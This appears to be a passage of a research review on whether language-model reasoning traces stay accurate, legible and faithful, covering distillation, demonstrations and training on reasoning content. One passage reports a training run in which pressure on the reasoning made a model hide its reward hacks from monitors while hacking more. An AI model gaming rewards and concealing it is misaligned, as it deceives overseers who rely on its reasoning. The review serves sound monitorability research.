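A distilled model's reasoning can become less accurate while staying fluent. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then judged each step of the trained model's reasoning, seeing only that step, the question and the correct answer. The researchers told it to ignore tone and fluency and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The error rates exclude the uncertain steps.

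The researchers repeated the experiment with other students. The accuracy figures for the first two rows come from a vote among 64 attempts.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False steps before | False steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 84.4% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.9% | 86.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
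| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The teacher's own error rate was 17.3%, so Qwen3-8B had not simply copied false claims from its training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student learns to write like an expert without having the knowledge to support each claim. Mistral, the weakest student, improved on both measures, perhaps because the traces taught it medical knowledge it lacked.

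Training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning steps worse, because a small shift can change the result of a vote. Training turned 159 of Qwen3-8B's wrong votes into right ones, and in 123 of those the right option had already been the runner-up. Each trace also makes many claims that are not tested by checking the chosen option. The share of false steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. Keeping only traces with right answers, a common way to prepare training data, would therefore let many false claims through.

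Every judge the researchers tried found a higher error rate after distillation, though the exact percentages depend on the judge. A clinical expert labelled 150 reasoning steps without knowing which model had written each one, and found errors in 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the distilled student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The expert's labels support the judges' finding but would be weak evidence alone, because the gap between the two students is only about 1.4 standard errors if about 50 steps came from each model.

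The student model used words such as "possibly" about as often after distillation as before, so readers get little warning of the change. When the researchers asked for an answer before any reasoning, the student's average confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation. It therefore seems to have settled on its answers later, so the false steps were not clearly added to justify an answer it had already chosen.

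The problem may be specific to subjects in which one can infer little about the steps from the answer. On a set of school science questions, the rate of false steps fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On GSM8K it rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but the teacher's steps were also worse than the original student's.

### Demonstrations and legibility

There is much less evidence on whether demonstrations make reasoning easier to read. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) had five reasoning models assess 8,600 political claims with one, two or four demonstrations in the prompt. They scored the reasoning traces with several automatic measures, including their own, MarODE. It combines how well neighbouring steps connect, how much the text repeats itself or changes direction, and how well the evidence supports each step.

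The number of demonstrations made almost no difference to MarODE scores. The median change was −0.0018 from one demonstration to two, and +0.0017 from two to four. Nandi and colleagues say in the text that the differences were not significant, but mark most of them as significant in their table. With so many traces, even a change too small to matter can be statistically significant, so their practical conclusion still holds for these scores.

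The study provides little evidence about legibility, however. It had no zero-shot condition, so it cannot show what the first demonstration contributes. If a model's output lacked the required structure, the researchers had it try again, up to five times, and kept the first valid trace. These retries could hide one of the most likely benefits of demonstrations, getting a model to set out its steps properly. MarODE is also only a rough substitute for a reader. Its correlation with expert judgements on four other sets of questions ranged from 0.17 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

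Sullivan and Koller provide some indirect evidence. They included two demonstrations in every prompt, during both training and testing, but reinforcement learning still made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did. Two clear examples were therefore not enough to keep the reasoning from becoming harder to follow. They may have reduced the problem, but the study had no runs without them for comparison.

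The experiments on prompts showed that demonstrations affect how models lay out their reasoning. A neat layout might help a reader find the 18 in the muffin working. Researchers could test this by inserting the same mistake into reasoning written with and without demonstrations, then counting how often readers find it in each.

### Training on how the reasoning looks

Developers can try to make reasoning easier to read by rewarding clearer text. DeepSeek did this after R1-Zero, an early version of R1, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced accuracy.

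Training on the content of the reasoning is riskier. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google then looked for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a page of forum posts, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

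Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who searched for those terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the reasoning was apparently hidden from whatever graded the model, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though this comparison involves only two runs.

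Disclosure declined, though the reasoning may have stayed just as easy to read throughout, so a test of legibility alone would miss the change. Fine-tuning a student model on reasoning traces could have a similar effect if developers remove every trace that mentions a shortcut but keep those that use one without mentioning it. None of these studies tested that.

### Legible or not, load-bearing or not

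Legibility and dependence can vary separately, which gives four combinations. Researchers have reported fairly clear cases of three.

| | Load-bearing | Not load-bearing |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | Larger Qwen3 models listed the contents of four boxes after every swap, and followed nearly all of the edits to those lists. | GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote out long additions digit by digit, but scrambling this working barely affected its accuracy. |
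| **Not legible** | Reasoning models wrote passages that looked like nonsense, and removing these considerably lowered their performance. | No clear case. |

The two legible cases come from Xin and from Bao and colleagues, who tested whether models depend on their reasoning but not whether people can read it. Their models wrote in formats that a person can plainly follow. The nonsensical passages come from Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), as Sullivan and Koller describe it. Removing a passage also leaves a gap in the text, which may itself do some harm, so the loss does not prove that the model was using the passage's content.

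The empty cell is for unreadable reasoning that a model writes of its own accord and does not use. The nearest example comes from Wei and colleagues, who had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answers. The dots did not raise its accuracy, but the researchers had chosen them.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used reinforcement learning to make three reasoning models write less. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became less useful for predicting the model's answers to similar questions, though it usually still disclosed the influence of hints. Before this training, Olmo 3 7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes about half the time for patients in the prediabetic range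 and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning was readable but had become a poor guide to its decisions, still presenting prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answers changed, so each answer may still have depended on the text before it.
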